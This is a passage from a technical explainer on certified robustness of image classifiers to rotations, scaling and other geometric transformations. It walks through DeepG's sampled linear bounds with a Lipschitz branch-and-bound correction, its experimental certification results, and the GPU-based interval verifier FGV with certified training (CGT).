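where $V$ is the volume of the box. The upper bound is the mirror image, so the lower one is enough to explain the method.

The average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre of the box. The average of $p$ doesn't depend on the line, so the sound line that is highest at the centre minimises $L$. For the pixel at (4, 0), turned clockwise by 0° to 10°, the best lower and upper lines are therefore the chord and the tangent at 5° from the earlier example.

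In general the problem is hard because the line must satisfy infinitely many conditions, one for each parameter value. DeepG therefore solves an easier problem first and then corrects the solution. It handles each pixel separately, so the work runs in parallel. For each piece of the parameter range, a 28 × 28 MNIST image needs 1,568 lines, and a CIFAR-10 image, which has three colour values per pixel, needs 6,144.

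### Step 1: fit a line to samples

DeepG picks $N$ random parameter values $\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_N$ in the box and computes the pixel value at each. It then solves

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(p(\kappa_i) - (w\cdot\kappa_i + b)\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\kappa_i + b \le p(\kappa_i)\ \text{ for all } i.$$

This is a *linear program* because the quantity to minimise and all the conditions are linear in the unknowns $w$ and $b$. Standard solvers find its exact optimum. With one angle there are only two unknowns, however many samples DeepG takes.

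Balunović and colleagues work through an example with an MNIST image whose pixel centres are two units apart. They follow the pixel at (5, 1) as the angle φ runs from 0 to π/4 radians (45°), the first of two pieces of a 90° range. Five random samples give the values in the second row below. The solver returns the line $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$.

| Angle φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
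| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Height of the line | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0 |

The line passes through the first and last samples. Minimising the average gap at the samples means maximising the line's height at the mean sample, φ = 0.38. A permitted line is at most 0.98 high at φ = 0.1 and at most 0.44 high at φ = 0.7. Since 0.38 lies 47% of the way from 0.1 to 0.7, the line's height at φ = 0.38 is at most 0.53 × 0.98 + 0.47 × 0.44, or about 0.73. The line through the first and last samples reaches this limit without rising above the other three, so it is optimal.

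A string pulled tight under the five points would trace their lower convex hull. The best lower line runs along the hull edge whose range of $\varphi$ contains the mean sample, 0.38. The lower hull has only one edge because the points arch upward. The upper line is found the same way from the upper hull, which has four edges. The edge over 0.38 joins the samples at 0.2 and 0.4, which gives the upper line $1.02 - 0.25\varphi$.

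Neither line is guaranteed to be sound. The samples missed both ends of the range, and the lower line is above the pixel value at both. At φ = 0 the line is at 1.07, but no pixel value exceeds 1. At the other end it is at 0.36, while the pixel value is about 0.30.

### Step 2: bound the worst violation

Let $w'$ and $b'$ be the coefficients from Step 1. The violation

$$f(\kappa) = w'\cdot\kappa + b' - p(\kappa)$$

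is positive wherever the line runs above the curve. DeepG needs a guaranteed upper limit on $f$ over the whole box, and more samples alone cannot give one. But $f$ is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that there is a limit on how fast it can change. A value at one point, together with such a limit, bounds the values around it.

Suppose a box runs from the corner $h_l$ to the corner $h_u$, and the slope of $f$ in direction $i$ is never steeper than $G_i$ inside it. Every point of the box is within half the box's width of the centre in each direction, so

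$$f(\kappa) \;\le\; f\!\left(\frac{h_l+h_u}{2}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i G_i\,(h_{u,i}-h_{l,i}).$$

This is too crude for a large box. Near the border of an MNIST image, a pixel beside a sharp black-white edge can change by about 0.24 per degree. Over a range of 3°, the second term would be about 0.37, more than a third of the full brightness scale. Splitting the box makes the second term smaller, but splitting the whole range finely would waste computation where the line is far below the curve.

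DeepG divides a box only if doing so could change the answer by more than a tolerance ε, chosen in advance. It keeps boxes in a *priority queue*, a list from which the box with the highest upper bound is taken first. It removes that box, divides it, and evaluates $f$ at the centre of each part. A part returns to the queue only if its upper bound exceeds $f_{\max} + \varepsilon$, where $f_{\max}$ is the largest value found so far. The search stops when no remaining box has a bound above that level. The true maximum then lies between $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\max} + \varepsilon$.

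Cohen and colleagues identify this search as a known algorithm, deterministic optimistic optimisation (DOO). They point out that its bounds stay valid throughout the search, so stopping early gives a looser but still valid line.

#### Limits on the slope

The search needs the limits $G_i$ for each box, since a limit for the whole range would be too pessimistic in most places. DeepG obtains them by *automatic differentiation*, in which a program applies the chain rule to each step of a calculation. The reverse-mode version works backwards from the result and gives the slopes for all parameters in one pass. DeepG runs it on intervals instead of numbers, so the result covers the slope at every point of the box. Interval arithmetic was too loose for the pixel values themselves, but here looseness mainly slows the search, because a larger $G_i$ makes it divide more boxes without changing the final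 tolerance.

Inside an interpolation cell, moving the preimage to the right changes the value at a rate between the brightness differences along the cell's bottom and top edges. Moving it up changes the value at a rate between the differences along the left and right edges. For the pixel at (4, 0), both horizontal differences are 0.6 and both vertical differences are 0.2. The preimage is $(4\cos\varphi, 4\sin\varphi)$, so the chain rule gives a slope of $-2.4\sin\varphi + 0.8\cos\varphi$ per radian.

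$f$ has no slope at a kink. Batten and colleagues, who use the same kind of search, prove that the steepest slope among the points where one exists is still a valid limit, because the change of $f$ along a straight path is the sum of its slopes, and isolated kinks add nothing to that sum. In practice, they compute a range of slopes for each interpolation cell the preimage may visit and take the smallest range that covers them all. Between 10° and 20°, the pixel at (4, 0) has a kink at 14.5°. If the next two pixels up are black, as before, this procedure bounds the slope between −0.083 and 0.014 per degree. The steepest true slope is −0.073 per degree.

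Two refinements speed up the search. If the slope in some direction has the same sign throughout a box, the maximum lies on one of the two faces perpendicular to that direction, so DeepG shrinks the box to that face. DeepG also divides the edge with the largest product of length and slope limit, whereas the usual rule is to divide the longest edge. Half this product is the edge's contribution to the upper bound. The product also makes angles and scale factors comparable, since it doesn't depend on whether the angle is in degrees or radians.

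#### A search in five boxes

The upper bound for the pixel at (4, 0) is simple enough to compute by hand. Suppose Step 1 samples only 0° and 10° and returns the chord between them, which is unsound. For an upper bound, the violation is the curve minus the line. With a tolerance of 0.005, the search goes as follows.

| Box | Violation at the centre | Limit on slope, per degree | Upper bound | Result |
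|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 10° | 0.0094 | 0.0038 | 0.0282 | Divide |
| 0° to 5° | Not needed | Positive throughout | 0.0094, at 5° | Discard |
| 5° to 10° | 0.0070 | 0.0038 | 0.0165 | Divide |
| 5° to 7.5° | 0.0088 | 0.0019 | 0.0111 | Discard |
| 7.5° to 10° | Not needed | Negative throughout | 0.0070, at 7.5° | Discard |

The largest violation found is 0.0094, so we can discard any box with an upper bound below 0.0144. In two of the five boxes, the sign of the slope reduces the box to a single angle, which is enough to discard it. The worst violation is therefore at most 0.0144. Raising the chord by that amount gives a sound upper line about 0.005 above the tangent at 5°, which is the best possible upper line.

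### Step 3: shift the line

Let $v$ be the largest violation that the search found. The true worst violation is at most $v + \varepsilon$, so lowering the line by that amount makes it sound:

$$w_l = w', \qquad b_l = b' - v - \varepsilon.$$

The slope stays the same. The search returns $f_{\max} + \varepsilon$ in the pseudocode of Balunović and colleagues, but their text treats the result as $f_{\max}$ and then subtracts ε. A program that followed both literally would lower the line by ε more than necessary, making the bound slightly looser but still sound.

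In the five-sample example, the search with ε = 0.02 gives $v = 0.08$. The line moves down by 0.10 and becomes $0.97 - 0.90\varphi$.

This shift is larger than the average gap of 0.09 at the samples, but most of it was unavoidable. A sound line can be at most 1 high at φ = 0 and about 0.30 high at φ = π/4, so it can be at most about 0.65 high in the middle. The line from Step 1 was 0.72 high there, and the shift lowers it to 0.62. Even with five samples, DeepG's line is therefore within about 0.03 of the best possible average gap. By comparison, a constant lower bound could be no higher than 0.30.

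Soundness depends only on the last two steps. Unlucky samples or an inexact linear-programming solution give a worse starting line, but Step 2 measures the violation of any line. Cohen and colleagues remark that one could in principle skip the fitting, since the shift corrects any line, but they find that fitting improves precision considerably. Rounding errors in Step 2 are more serious, because underestimating the violation would leave the final line unsound.

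### Several parameters and combined transformations

With $d$ parameters, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane with one slope for each parameter and a constant, so the linear program has $d+1$ unknowns. Cohen and colleagues prove that it always has an optimal solution that touches $d+1$ of the samples, provided the samples don't all lie in one lower-dimensional plane. This is why the line in the one-angle example touched two samples. The search in Step 2 doesn't change, because its upper bound already adds up the contributions of all directions.

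Combining transformations changes only the formula for the preimage. If we rotate an image by θ and then enlarge it by λ, we find the preimage by undoing the enlargement and then the rotation:

$$R_\theta^{-1}\bigl(S_\lambda^{-1}(x,y)\bigr) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta,\; -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta).$$

For the pixel at (4, 0), clockwise angles φ from 0° to 10° and scale factors from 1 to 1.1 keep the preimage in one interpolation cell, and the pixel function is

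$$p(\varphi,\lambda) = -1.6 + \frac{2.4\cos\varphi + 0.8\sin\varphi}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose Step 1 samples the four corners of this box. One optimal lower plane, with φ in degrees, is $0.8 + 0.0093\varphi - 2.18(\lambda - 1)$. It touches three corners and passes 0.009 below the fourth. It isn't sound, because the pixel value curves below the plane between the corners as λ changes. At φ = 0° and λ = 1.05, the plane's value is 0.691 and the pixel value is 0.686.

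To start the search, interval arithmetic bounds the slope of the violation by 0.27 per radian for the angle and 0.36 per unit for the scale factor. Multiplying these by the edge lengths, 0.175 radians and 0.1, gives 0.046 and 0.036. The violation at the centre is −0.006, so the first upper bound is −0.006 + ½(0.046 + 0.036) = 0.035, and DeepG divides the angle first. The true maximum is 0.005, so the bound needs further refinement over both parameters. Halving every edge of a box produces four boxes with two parameters and thirty-two with five.

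Brightness and contrast add little difficulty. A brightness offset β adds β to the pixel value, so a plane with slope 1 in β represents it without error. A contrast factor α multiplies the interpolated value, so the slope in α is that value, which lies between 0 and 1.

The movement must be invertible, so that each pixel of the new image has one preimage, but it need not be one of the usual four. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) extends DeepG to objects described by points in three dimensions, and covers tapering and twisting as well as rotation and shearing. Its main addition is a table of each transformation's derivatives with respect to its parameters and the coordinates it acts on. The coordinate derivatives are needed for the chain rule when one transformation is applied after another. The rest of DeepG is used unchanged.

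### From pixel bounds to a verifier

DeepG passes its linear bounds on the pixels to DeepPoly. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses both tools to prove that adversarial images, made to fool a network, still fool it after a range of geometric changes.

For pixel $i$, let the lower line be $\underline w_i\cdot\kappa + \underline b_i$ and the upper line $\overline w_i\cdot\kappa + \overline b_i$. The relaxation is then the set of images $x$ for which *some single* κ in the box satisfies

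$$\underline w_i\cdot\kappa + \underline b_i \;\le\; x_i \;\le\; \overline w_i\cdot\kappa + \overline b_i \qquad\text{for every pixel } i.$$

The verifier treats the parameters as inputs that come before the pixels, so that all pixels share the same κ. If each pixel could have its own κ, the set would be an ordinary box of intervals and the slopes would be useless. In *ERAN*, the toolkit from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab that contains DeepPoly, the user specifies the number of transformation parameters for this analysis.

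For a neuron in the first layer that computes $\sum_i a_i x_i$, the usual rule for weighted sums gives

$$\sum_i a_i x_i \;\le\; \sum_{a_i>0} a_i(\overline w_i\cdot\kappa + \overline b_i) + \sum_{a_i<0} a_i(\underline w_i\cdot\kappa + \underline b_i) \;=\; W\cdot\kappa + B.$$

The bound now combines hundreds of pixels into one linear function of the parameter. The slopes can cancel in $W$, as in the two-pixel example, but the gaps between the lines and the true pixel values add up, each contributing $|a_i|$ times its size to the bound. If 784 weights have an average size of 0.05 and every gap is 0.02, the bound is about 0.8 too high. The lines therefore need to be tight even when each pixel's error looks negligible.

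To bound the input of a later ReLU, DeepPoly back-substitutes through the earlier layers and the pixel bounds until it has a linear function of κ, then takes that function's largest or smallest value over the box. At the last layer, the same procedure gives a linear lower bound on the correct class's score minus another class's score. When the rotation angle is the only parameter, the verifier only has to evaluate this bound at the two ends of the angle range. If it is positive at both, the correct class scores higher than the other class at every angle in the range.

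### What optimality means

Balunović and colleagues prove that their lines approach the best possible ones as the number of samples grows. Let $(w^*, b^*)$ be the sound line with the smallest average gap and $(w_l, b_l)$ the line that DeepG returns. For every δ > 0 there is a number $N_\delta$ such that, with more than $N_\delta$ samples,

$$\bigl|L(w_l,b_l) - L(w^*,b^*)\bigr| < \delta + \varepsilon$$

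with high probability. The probability concerns only tightness. The line is sound whatever the samples.

This can be proved if the coefficients stay within fixed limits. By the law of large numbers, the average gap at the samples approaches the average gap over the whole box, for all permitted lines at once. The best sound line satisfies the conditions at the samples, so the line from Step 1 has an average gap there no larger than the best sound line's. With many samples, its average gap over the box can be only slightly larger than that of the best sound line. As the samples fill the box, every parameter value comes close to one where the violation is zero or negative. Since the violation cannot change fast, its maximum shrinks towards zero, and Step 3 lowers the line by hardly more than ε. The lowered line is sound, so its average gap cannot be smaller than that of the best sound line.

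The theorem guarantees a nearly optimal average gap but does not determine which line is chosen, and lines with the same average gap can differ greatly in how useful they are for verifying a network. Suppose a parameter $t$ ranges from −1 to 1 and a pixel has the value $0.2 + 0.6|t|$, which is lowest at $t = 0$. Every line through that lowest point with a slope between −0.6 and 0.6 is a sound lower bound with an average gap of 0.3. The flat line shows that the pixel never falls below 0.2, so a verifier can use it to prove that the pixel stays above 0.1. The line with slope 0.6 drops to −0.4 at $t = -1$, so a verifier given only that line cannot prove this.

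Random sampling tends to produce the worse kind of line. With a thousand samples, the mean sample is typically about 0.02 from the centre, while the nearest samples on either side of the valley's bottom are only about 0.002 away. The hull edge at the mean sample then lies along one side of the valley, so the linear program returns one of the two steepest lines. Such valleys can occur in practice, because pixel functions usually have a kink at zero rotation, which is the centre of a range such as −3° to 3°. Splitting that range in half moves the kink to a boundary.

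Even without a tie, the smallest average gap may be the wrong target. With the same two black pixels above, the pixel at (4, 0) rises from 0.80 to 0.92 over the first 14.5° of clockwise rotation, then falls to 0 at 30°. By DeepG's measure, the best lower line is the chord from 0.80 to 0, and the best upper line touches the curve at its peak and at 30°. At 0° this upper line reaches 1.79, although no pixel can be brighter than 1. A constant upper bound of 0.92 has an average gap only 0.03 larger and is much tighter near 0°, so it would be better for a network that is close to changing its label at small angles. Choosing well requires knowing how strongly each pixel affects the network's output at each angle, but DeepG computes its constraints without using the network.

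The same pixel also shows that one pair of lines bounds a sharply bent curve only loosely. The two best lines are 0.49 apart on average, about half the brightness scale, and neither more samples nor a smaller tolerance would bring them closer. Splitting the range at 15°, close to the kink, leaves two nearly straight pieces and reduces the average distance to 0.05, but it requires a second verifier run. Batten and colleagues later avoided the extra run by allowing several lines on each side of the curve.

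## What DeepG certified, and on which networks

Balunović and colleagues ran ten experiments to test whether tighter constraints on pixels lead to more proofs. This was the first broad comparison of linear and interval bounds on transformed images. Some experiments combined up to five parameters, and the conference's meta-review described the paper as apparently the first that could verify such combinations.

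The images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. Balunović and colleagues picked 100 random test images per dataset and discarded those that the network misclassified before any transformation. They used convolutional networks with three layers and 9,618 neurons for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and with four layers and 45,216 neurons for CIFAR-10. One reviewer of their paper objected that these networks were extremely small.

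Each experiment used its own network, trained with data augmentation and PGD training together. *Data augmentation* trains a network on randomly transformed copies of the images, here using the transformation to be certified. *PGD training* uses images with small pixel changes found by projected gradient descent, a search for inputs that raise the network's loss. The results therefore apply to networks trained for one particular transformation, unlike the ordinary classifiers that Engstrom and colleagues easily fooled.

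For the interval baseline, Balunović and colleagues extended the method of Singh and colleagues from rotation to the other transformations. They let the interval analysis subdivide each piece internally until it took about as long as DeepG. They then passed both the interval bounds and DeepG's constraints to the same verifier, DeepPoly, with the same network and splits, so any difference in the certified rate comes from the constraints.

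They also ran a random attack, which tried 100 random parameter values per image and succeeded if the network misclassified any of the transformed images. If an image was neither certified nor successfully attacked, its robustness remains undecided.

### Results for rotation, scaling and combinations

The percentages below cover seven of the ten experiments and exclude the discarded images. The last column gives the number of images DeepG certified out of all 100. All ranges run in both directions, so "30°" means −30° to 30°.

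| Dataset and transformation | Attack succeeded | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG | Undecided with DeepG | DeepG, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% | 12% | 86 |
| MNIST, shift 2 pixels along each axis | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% | 22% | 77 |
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% | 66% | 34 |
| MNIST, shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 0% | 1.0% | 72.0% | 28% | 72 |
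| Fashion-MNIST, scaling 20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% | 18% | 63 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% | 1% | 65 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 3.8% | 0% | 54.4% | 42% | 43 |

DeepG certified far more images than intervals in every experiment. Intervals certified between 7% and 28% of images in the experiments with a single parameter. In the seven experiments with several parameters, they certified at most 3.5%, and in five of those, none. A likely reason is that the number of pieces multiplies with each parameter, so every piece has to stay fairly wide, and wide pieces hurt intervals most.

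With many more verifier runs, intervals would certify more than these rates. Cohen and colleagues reproduced DeepG's MNIST rotation result with ten pieces of 6° each, while Singh and colleagues had needed half-degree batches for their single interval proof. The experiment measures how much the linear bounds gain over intervals when both methods get the same number of runs.

DeepG's certification rate falls sharply when the ranges widen. On MNIST, it certified 72% of images for five transformation parameters with narrow ranges, but only 34% for four parameters with wider ones. Even the wider ranges are quite mild, since a rotation of 5° combined with 5% scaling barely changes how a digit looks to a person.

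### What the undecided images mean

For CIFAR-10 rotation, DeepG certified 65 of the 74 correctly classified images and the attack broke 8, leaving one undecided. No sound method could have certified more than 66, so better constraints could have certified at most one more image on this network. For Fashion-MNIST scaling, DeepG certified 63 of 89 images and the attack broke 10. The other 16 may be robust images that DeepG failed to certify, or images that the network misclassifies at a scale factor the attack missed.

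On MNIST rotation, DeepG left 12 of 98 images undecided because its 6° pieces were too wide for the proof. When Cohen and colleagues reran it with 1° pieces, it certified all 98, which showed that the network was robust on those 12 images too.

The combinations are harder to interpret because the attack is weak there. A hundred random points in a box with four parameters are about as dense as a grid with three values per parameter. The attack found no errors for the four-parameter MNIST combination, but with such sparse sampling this is only modest evidence that the 66 undecided images are robust.

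### Converting between the two certified rates

DeepG certifies 87.8% of correctly classified images for both MNIST rotation and CIFAR-10 rotation, which is 86 of 100 images for MNIST but only 65 of 100 for CIFAR-10. Multiplying this kind of rate by the share of images classified correctly gives the rate among all images, so the 28.4% for intervals on CIFAR-10 becomes 21%. Yang and colleagues list the converted DeepG rates for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For Fashion-MNIST, the 63 in the table is the whole number that fits the published percentages.

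DeepG's 65% comes from a hundred CIFAR-10 images, on which the network's accuracy was 74%, nine points higher. Yang and colleagues put the 65% next to an accuracy of 71.2%, which makes the difference look like about six points, but the 71.2% is for the full test set.

The rates are also imprecise as estimates for a whole test set because the samples are so small. The standard error of 87.8% on 74 images is about four percentage points. This hardly matters for the comparison with intervals, where the differences are much larger and both methods were tested on the same images, but it does matter when a later method improves on DeepG by two or three points on a different sample.

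### How precise the lines need to be

DeepG has two settings that trade time for tightness: the number of samples for the linear program and the tolerance ε of the search for the worst violation. Balunović and colleagues varied both for rotations of up to 2° combined with scaling by up to 5%.

| Samples | Tolerance | Average distance between the lines | Certified | Time for the constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
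| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

The first two rows differ only in tolerance. The second setting takes a tenth of a second longer and raises the certified rate by 42 points. For the first-layer neuron considered earlier, with 784 weights of average size 0.05, it also reduces the slack in the neuron's input range from about 1.25 to about 0.4.

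Halving the average distance again, from 0.010 to 0.005, takes almost forty times as long and adds less than two points. The distance levels off because the pixel functions are curved. A hundred samples were nearly enough here, so the theorem about large numbers of samples matters little in practice.

### Training decides how much DeepG can prove

All the networks so far were trained with both augmentation and PGD. To see what each contributes, Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST architecture in six ways and tried to certify shifts of up to 2 pixels along both axes. The augmentation shifted training images by up to 4 pixels.

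Two of the six networks were trained with DiffAI instead of PGD. DiffAI encloses each training image in a box of possible pixel changes, propagates the box through the network, and trains on the worst loss that the resulting bounds allow. PGD training uses individual high-loss images found by a search, whereas DiffAI trains the network to be provably correct on the whole box. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) developed DiffAI further for large networks.

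The last column below shows DeepG's certification rate divided by the share of images that survived the attack. This roughly separates how robust a network is from how easy its robustness is to prove.

| Training | Attack succeeded | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG | DeepG, among images that survived the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.0% | 0% | 12.0% | 25% |
| Augmentation | 4.0% | 0% | 46.5% | 48% |
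| PGD | 45.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 37% |
| DiffAI | 51.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% | 35% |
| PGD and augmentation | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% | 78% |
| DiffAI and augmentation | 6.0% | 42.0% | 66.0% | 70% |

The six networks have similar ordinary accuracy, from 98.0% to 99.1%, but DeepG's certified rate ranges from 12% to 77%. The pixel constraints do not depend on the network, so the whole difference in certified rate comes from training.

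Augmentation mainly makes the network more robust. It reduces the attack's success rate from 52% to 4%, and an image that the network misclassifies after some shift cannot be certified. PGD training alone hardly changes the attack's success rate, but adding it to augmentation raises the certified rate from 46.5% to 77%, even though the attack already failed on 96% of images with augmentation alone.

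Training against pixel noise helps because DeepG's relaxation includes images that differ slightly from truly shifted ones. At any given shift, a pixel's true value and its value in any image the relaxation allows both lie between DeepG's two lines, so they differ by at most the distance between the lines. The relaxation therefore contains, in effect, shifted images with a little independent noise on every pixel, and a proof requires the network to withstand the shift and the noise together. Augmentation prepares the network for the shift and PGD training prepares it for the noise, which explains why the combination works much better than either alone.

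DiffAI with augmentation is the only training method in the table for which interval bounds achieve a substantial certification rate. DeepG still certifies more, but its lead shrinks from 77 points to 24. Interval bounds also treat the image as having independent noise on every pixel, though much more of it, and DiffAI trains the network to tolerate a whole box of such changes.

### Two larger networks

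Balunović and colleagues also certified two residual networks on CIFAR-10. A residual network has shortcuts that add the input of one or more layers to their output. ResNet-Tiny has 312,000 neurons, about seven times as many as the earlier CIFAR-10 network, and ResNet-18 has 558,000. Because certifying such large networks is difficult, the experiment covered only rotations of up to 2°.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG | Verifier time per image |
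|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | PGD | 83.8% | 1.3% | 91.1% | 528 s |
| ResNet-18 | DiffAI | 40.2% | 77.8% | 82.2% | 1,652 s |

Nearly every proof on ResNet-Tiny depends on the linear bounds, but intervals do almost as well on ResNet-18. If both experiments again started from 100 images, the linear bounds certified 72 images and intervals certified 1 on ResNet-Tiny, compared with 37 and 35 on ResNet-18. The two-image difference on ResNet-18 is too small to conclude much about the two relaxations.

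The 77.8% interval certification rate on ResNet-18 excludes more than half of the test images, because the network misclassifies them even without rotation. Out of all test images, DeepG certified about twice as many on ResNet-Tiny as either method did on ResNet-18.

Networks trained with DiffAI on CIFAR-10 often have low accuracy. Mirman and colleagues trained six large networks to withstand pixel changes of up to 8/255, and the networks' accuracies ranged from 28% to 40%. They list 40.2% for ResNet-Tiny and 32.3% for ResNet-18, whereas Balunović and colleagues give 40.2% for ResNet-18. Balunović and colleagues may have retrained the network, or one of the papers may have mixed up the names. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between intervals and DeepG, which used the same network for both.

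The two residual networks differ in both architecture and training, so comparing them is not enough to determine which difference made intervals succeed. The same pattern appeared in the MNIST shift experiment, which kept the architecture fixed, and this suggests that training was the reason.

The running times also depend on the network. For the residual networks, DeepG took 25 seconds on average to compute the constraints, a small fraction of the verifier's time. Balunović and colleagues describe the constraints as a small part of the total running time, while Yang and colleagues call them the main bottleneck of existing geometric verifiers. Both descriptions can be right, because the time to compute constraints depends on the image and the number of pieces, while the verifier's time grows with the network. Yang and colleagues timed DeepG on the small networks, where a complete certification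 took 19 seconds per image for MNIST rotation, 78 seconds for CIFAR-10 rotation, and about 160 seconds for the four-parameter combinations in the first table.

The benefit of tighter bounds therefore depends on how the network was trained. With an accurate PGD-trained network, they can increase the share of images certified from almost none to most. They add little for a network trained on boxes, though that training may greatly reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues concluded that training networks for certification is more effective than tightening the bounds.

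## Training networks so that interval bounds suffice

Yang and colleagues based that conclusion on a system that makes the opposite choices from DeepG. They bound every pixel by a plain interval, split the parameter range into hundreds to hundreds of thousands of pieces, and train the network to be provably correct on the resulting boxes. Their Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) computes the intervals on a GPU and propagates them through the network. Certified Geometric Training (CGT) uses FGV's bounds in the training loss.

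Training needs a much faster program than certification does, because it has to bound every training image in each pass. Semantify-NN's interval program takes 33 seconds to bound a batch of 256 MNIST digits under rotation, so one pass over the 60,000 training digits would take more than two hours. FGV bounds the same batch in 0.003 seconds, and a full pass of CGT takes about 3.5 seconds.

### Interval bounds on a GPU

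FGV uses the same kind of interval arithmetic that gave the pixel at (4, 0) its range of 0.23 to 1.52, and its bounds are no tighter. It is faster because it reorganises the work. A sequential program takes one pixel of the new image at a time, finds the original pixels near its possible preimages, and computes only their weights. The number of these neighbours varies from pixel to pixel, which is inefficient on a GPU because a GPU is fast only when it does the same calculation on many numbers at once.

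Yang and colleagues give the example of scaling a 3 × 3 image up or down by at most 2%. FGV first applies the inverse formula to all nine pixel positions together, using the interval from 0.98 to 1.02 as the scale factor. The top-left pixel, at (−1, 1), has a preimage with $u$ between −1.02 and −0.98 and $v$ between 0.98 and 1.02.

Next, FGV computes the weight of every original pixel in every new pixel, which gives 81 weights in the example and about 615,000 for an MNIST image. Only 25 of the 81 are nonzero, because the other original pixels are too far from the new pixel to contribute. For larger images, more than 99% of the weights are typically zero. FGV therefore keeps only the nonzero weights, in one list, and records the row and column of the original pixel that each weight multiplies. A second list records how many consecutive weights belong to each new pixel, here 4, 2, 4, 2, 1,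 2, 4, 2 and 4.

Only the last step uses an actual image. FGV looks up the pixel values at the listed rows and columns, multiplies them by the weights, and sums the products in consecutive groups of the recorded lengths, with four terms for the top-left pixel.

| Original pixel | Value | Range of the weight | Range of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.55 | 0.960 to 1 | 0.528 to 0.550 |
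| Top middle | 0.50 | 0 to 0.020 | 0 to 0.010 |
| Middle left | 0.53 | 0 to 0.020 | 0 to 0.010 |
| Centre | 0.49 | 0 to 0.0004 | 0 to 0.0002 |

The computed bounds on the sum are 0.53 and 0.57, but the true value stays between 0.53 and 0.55. The interval is almost twice as wide as it should be, again because the weights in the upper bound add up to more than 1.

The list of weights depends on the transformation and the image size but not on the pixel values, so FGV builds it once for each piece of the parameter range and reuses it for every image in the batch and every colour channel. Yang and colleagues also ran FGV on a CPU, one image at a time, to measure the GPU's contribution. On MNIST, it was still 135 times as fast as Semantify-NN's program. The GPU and the sharing within a batch accounted for the remaining factor of about 85.

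### One random interval per training step

Let $X_{[a,b]}$ be the box that FGV computes for the image $x$ and all angles from $a$ to $b$. Propagating the box through the network $f$ gives a range for each class score. The worst-case scores $\hat f(X_{[a,b]})$ are the lower end of the range for the right class $y$ and the upper end for every other class. If $y$ has the highest of these scores, FGV has certified the piece $[a,b]$.

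Ideally, the loss would cover all $K$ pieces $X_1,\dots,X_K$ of the parameter range:

$$\gamma\,\ell\bigl(f(x),y\bigr) + \frac{1-\gamma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\bigl(\hat f(X_k),y\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between accuracy and certifiability. With thousands of pieces, this loss would take far too long to compute. Yang and colleagues therefore draw one random angle θ for each batch of images and use

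$$\gamma\,\ell\bigl(f(x_\theta),y\bigr) + (1-\gamma)\,\ell\bigl(\hat f(X_{[\theta-\nu,\,\theta+\nu]}),y\bigr),$$

where $x_\theta$ is the image rotated by θ and ν is half the width of the interval. The first term is ordinary training with data augmentation. The second is the worst-case loss on one small interval around the same angle.

The average of the second term over all values of θ equals the average worst-case loss over all intervals of that width in the range. Each training step therefore gives a noisy estimate of the right change to the weights, and the noise averages out over many steps. The same argument justifies using a small batch of images instead of the whole dataset in ordinary training.

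Training can cover very little of the transformation range for any one image. For CIFAR-10 rotation, the intervals are at most 0.001° wide in a 20° range, and the network trains on at most 90 of them per image, which together cover less than half a percent of the range. Over the whole dataset, however, it trains on about 35,000 random intervals, with a combined length similar to that of the range. The method therefore depends on the network generalizing from one image and angle to others.

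The random intervals also give no guarantee by themselves. One bad piece in 100,000 barely changes an average, so FGV must still check every piece after training.

Training starts with ordinary cross-entropy alone, for 15 passes on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10. The weight γ then falls gradually from 1 to 0.5 while the intervals widen from zero. Making them wider than the pieces used for certification leaves a safety margin at certification time but lowers ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried training intervals from one to three times as wide as those pieces, for CIFAR-10 networks facing rotation of up to 2° and shearing of up to 2%. The certified rate rose from 45.6% to a peak of 51.7% at two and a half times the width, while ordinary accuracy fell steadily from 73.5% to 66.6%.

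A relaxation that works well for certifying a finished network can be a poor one to train with, and loose intervals may even be an advantage during training. Jovanović and Balunović (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, studied why networks trained with interval bounds often end up with higher certified robustness than networks trained with tighter relaxations. They found that, besides tightness, it matters how continuously the bounds change with the weights and how sensitive they are to those changes. For instance, a tiny change in the weights can switch DeepPoly from one lower limit for a ReLU to another. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes the resulting losses as discontinuous and uneven, which makes it hard for gradient descent to find good weights.

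### The comparison with DeepG

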